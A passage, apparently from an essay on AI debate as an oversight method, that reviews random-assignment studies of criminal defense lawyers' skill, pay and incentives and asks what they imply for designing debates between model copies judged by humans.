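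Lawyers with ten more years in the office obtained sentences about 17 per cent shorter, while the rank of a lawyer's law school made no detectable difference. In a later paper, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (2008), Abrams and Yoon report that they could explain twice as much of the variation in sentences when they took into account which lawyer handled each case.

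More experienced lawyers don't always get better results. *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) studied 180 private lawyers in Travis County, Texas, whom the court appointed to minor criminal cases from a rotating list. Having a lawyer at the 90th percentile rather than the 10th raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points, compared with an average dismissal rate of 53 per cent. The better lawyers were less experienced and less likely to have attended a top law school. Researchers who hire advocates would do better to test them than to rely on their CVs.

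Neither study can show whether the better lawyers were more able or worked harder. Random assignment removes differences between the cases, but it doesn't separate a lawyer's skill from their effort.

### Salaries, flat fees and hourly fees

Differences between groups of lawyers can be larger. In Philadelphia, a public defender's office represented every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer, and judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) analysed 3,157 of these defendants, charged between 1994 and 2005.

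Some defendants changed lawyers, often because of a conflict of interest. By the formal arraignment, an early court hearing, public defenders represented 59.2 per cent of the defendants originally assigned to them and 15.5 per cent of the others. The two groups' rates of life imprisonment were 19.5 and 26.2 per cent. This 6.7-point difference understates the lawyers' effect, because the original assignment changed who represented only 43.7 per cent of defendants. Dividing one figure by the other gives an effect of

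6.7 / 43.7 = 15 percentage points,

a reduction of more than half. After further adjustments, Anderson and Heaton put the reduction at 62 per cent, and estimate that public defenders cut the expected time in prison by 24 per cent.

They also report a 19 per cent reduction in murder convictions, but this result is less certain because the same simple calculation gives only 9 per cent, and the underlying difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

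The private lawyers' pay gave them little reason to prepare. They received a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial. In comparable federal cases, lawyers spent a median of 436 hours on preparation, and a lawyer who did that for $2,000 would have earned $4.59 an hour. A full day in court paid another $400, so a five-day trial could bring in about as much as all the preparation. In interviews, judges and lawyers said the private lawyers prepared less. Anderson had once worked for the defenders' organisation, which is a reason for some caution about the interviews, though not about the random assignment.

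Public defenders and appointed lawyers differed in more than their pay. Public defenders worked in pairs, had investigators, and could hire expert witnesses without asking a judge for money. Some judges had traditionally appointed political allies. The 62 per cent figure therefore reflects the combined effect of pay, teamwork, resources and the choice of lawyers.

Paying appointed lawyers by the hour may narrow the gap, but it does not close it. *An Analysis of the Performance of Federal Indigent Defense Counsel* (Iyengar, 2007) compared salaried federal defenders with private lawyers whom the courts paid by the hour, again using random assignment. The defenders' clients received sentences about 16 per cent shorter, compared with about 31 per cent in Philadelphia. The Philadelphia gap may have been larger because appointed lawyers there received flat fees, or because every case was a murder.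 The lawyers' experience, wages, law school and caseload accounted for more than half of the federal difference, which suggests that the two groups differed in more than how they were paid.

Hourly fees can also turn into flat ones. *The Problematic Structure of Indigent Defense Delivery* explains that many courts cap the total and that lawyers soon reach the cap. At $50 an hour with a $500 cap, for example, the eleventh hour is unpaid. Oversight researchers would create the same problem if they paid by the hour but capped the hours.

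A better way to isolate effort is to compare how the same lawyers do for clients who hired them and for clients the court assigned to them. Agan, Freedman and Owens did this in *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?*, using a large Texas jurisdiction where many lawyers took both kinds of client. Assigned clients did worse overall, partly because their cases were different, but the same lawyers also got worse results for assigned clients. The gap did not come mainly from bad lawyers taking court appointments.

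This is the best evidence here that incentives change how well a capable advocate performs. It isn't conclusive, because the defendants who could afford to hire a lawyer weren't chosen at random and may have been easier to defend in ways the records don't show. Work by Michael Roach, which Anderson and Heaton cite, instead attributes appointed lawyers' worse results to which lawyers are willing to accept the work.

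Pay also seems to matter. Mikdash and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Landon of a statewide cut in lawyers' hourly pay. After the cut, dismissals became 5.5 per cent less likely and jail or prison 6.5 per cent more likely. Lawyers may have worked less on each case, or the better ones may have stopped taking appointments. A researcher who cut the pay of hired debaters could face either problem.

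### Unequal advocates and the case for identical ones

Critics of adversarial justice object that the side with the better lawyer may win even when the other side has the better case. The system works as intended only if both sides can investigate and argue roughly equally well, and the Philadelphia results show that real courts can fall far short of this. Many defendants there would have received different sentences for the same conduct if a public defender's office in the city had represented them.

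Unequal skill is especially harmful because partisans hide facts that hurt their own side. In Lind and colleagues' experiment, partisan lawyers passed on almost none of these facts, so the judge depended on the opponent to find them, and an unskilled or overworked opponent might not. Lawyers' overconfidence is another problem. Spamann describes earlier experiments in which people overestimated the strength of their own case and failed to settle.

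Supporters of AI debate can reply that two copies of one model, given equal time and access to evidence, are equally skilled, so neither side can win by paying for a better advocate.

Having two copies of the same model debate each other removes the difference in general ability, but not necessarily the difference in how well the model argues each side, since models often defend correct answers better than incorrect ones. Also, if the model can't recognise a flaw in an argument, neither copy will point it out, whereas two lawyers with different training might notice different flaws.

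Developers could also limit each copy to the same amount of searching, so that the side with the weaker case could not look harder than the other. Equal limits give the judge a more accurate picture if the first search usually finds a fair sample of the evidence, but if it often misses something important, the limits remove the losing side's chance to correct the mistake.

### Why a courtroom is a poor model of a debate

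Most criminal cases never reach trial, the stage that resembles a debate. The Las Vegas office told Abrams and Yoon that far fewer than 5 per cent of its serious cases went to trial. Lawyers did much of their work in private negotiations with prosecutors, where the outcome depends on what each side expects a court to do and how much it wants to avoid a trial. In Philadelphia, having a public defender made a client about 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty. Anderson and Heaton suggest that the defenders were better at persuading clients to admit to lesser charges and so avoid life sentences. That skill is valuable, but it consists partly of judging when a client should plead guilty instead of having the case argued at trial.

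An appointed lawyer's work also requires the client's agreement. A defendant can reject a good offer, hire someone else or insist on a trial. A debater in AI oversight has no client and can choose whichever argument seems most likely to convince the judge.

The most serious difference is that courts rarely learn the truth afterwards. If better lawyers reduce convictions, they may be saving innocent people from prison or helping guilty people avoid it. Court records don't show which, and a shorter sentence isn't necessarily more just. Oversight researchers usually know the right answer. They could assign advocates to questions at random, as Las Vegas assigned lawyers to defendants, and collect enough verdicts on each advocate to measure whether judges are more accurate when both advocates are better.
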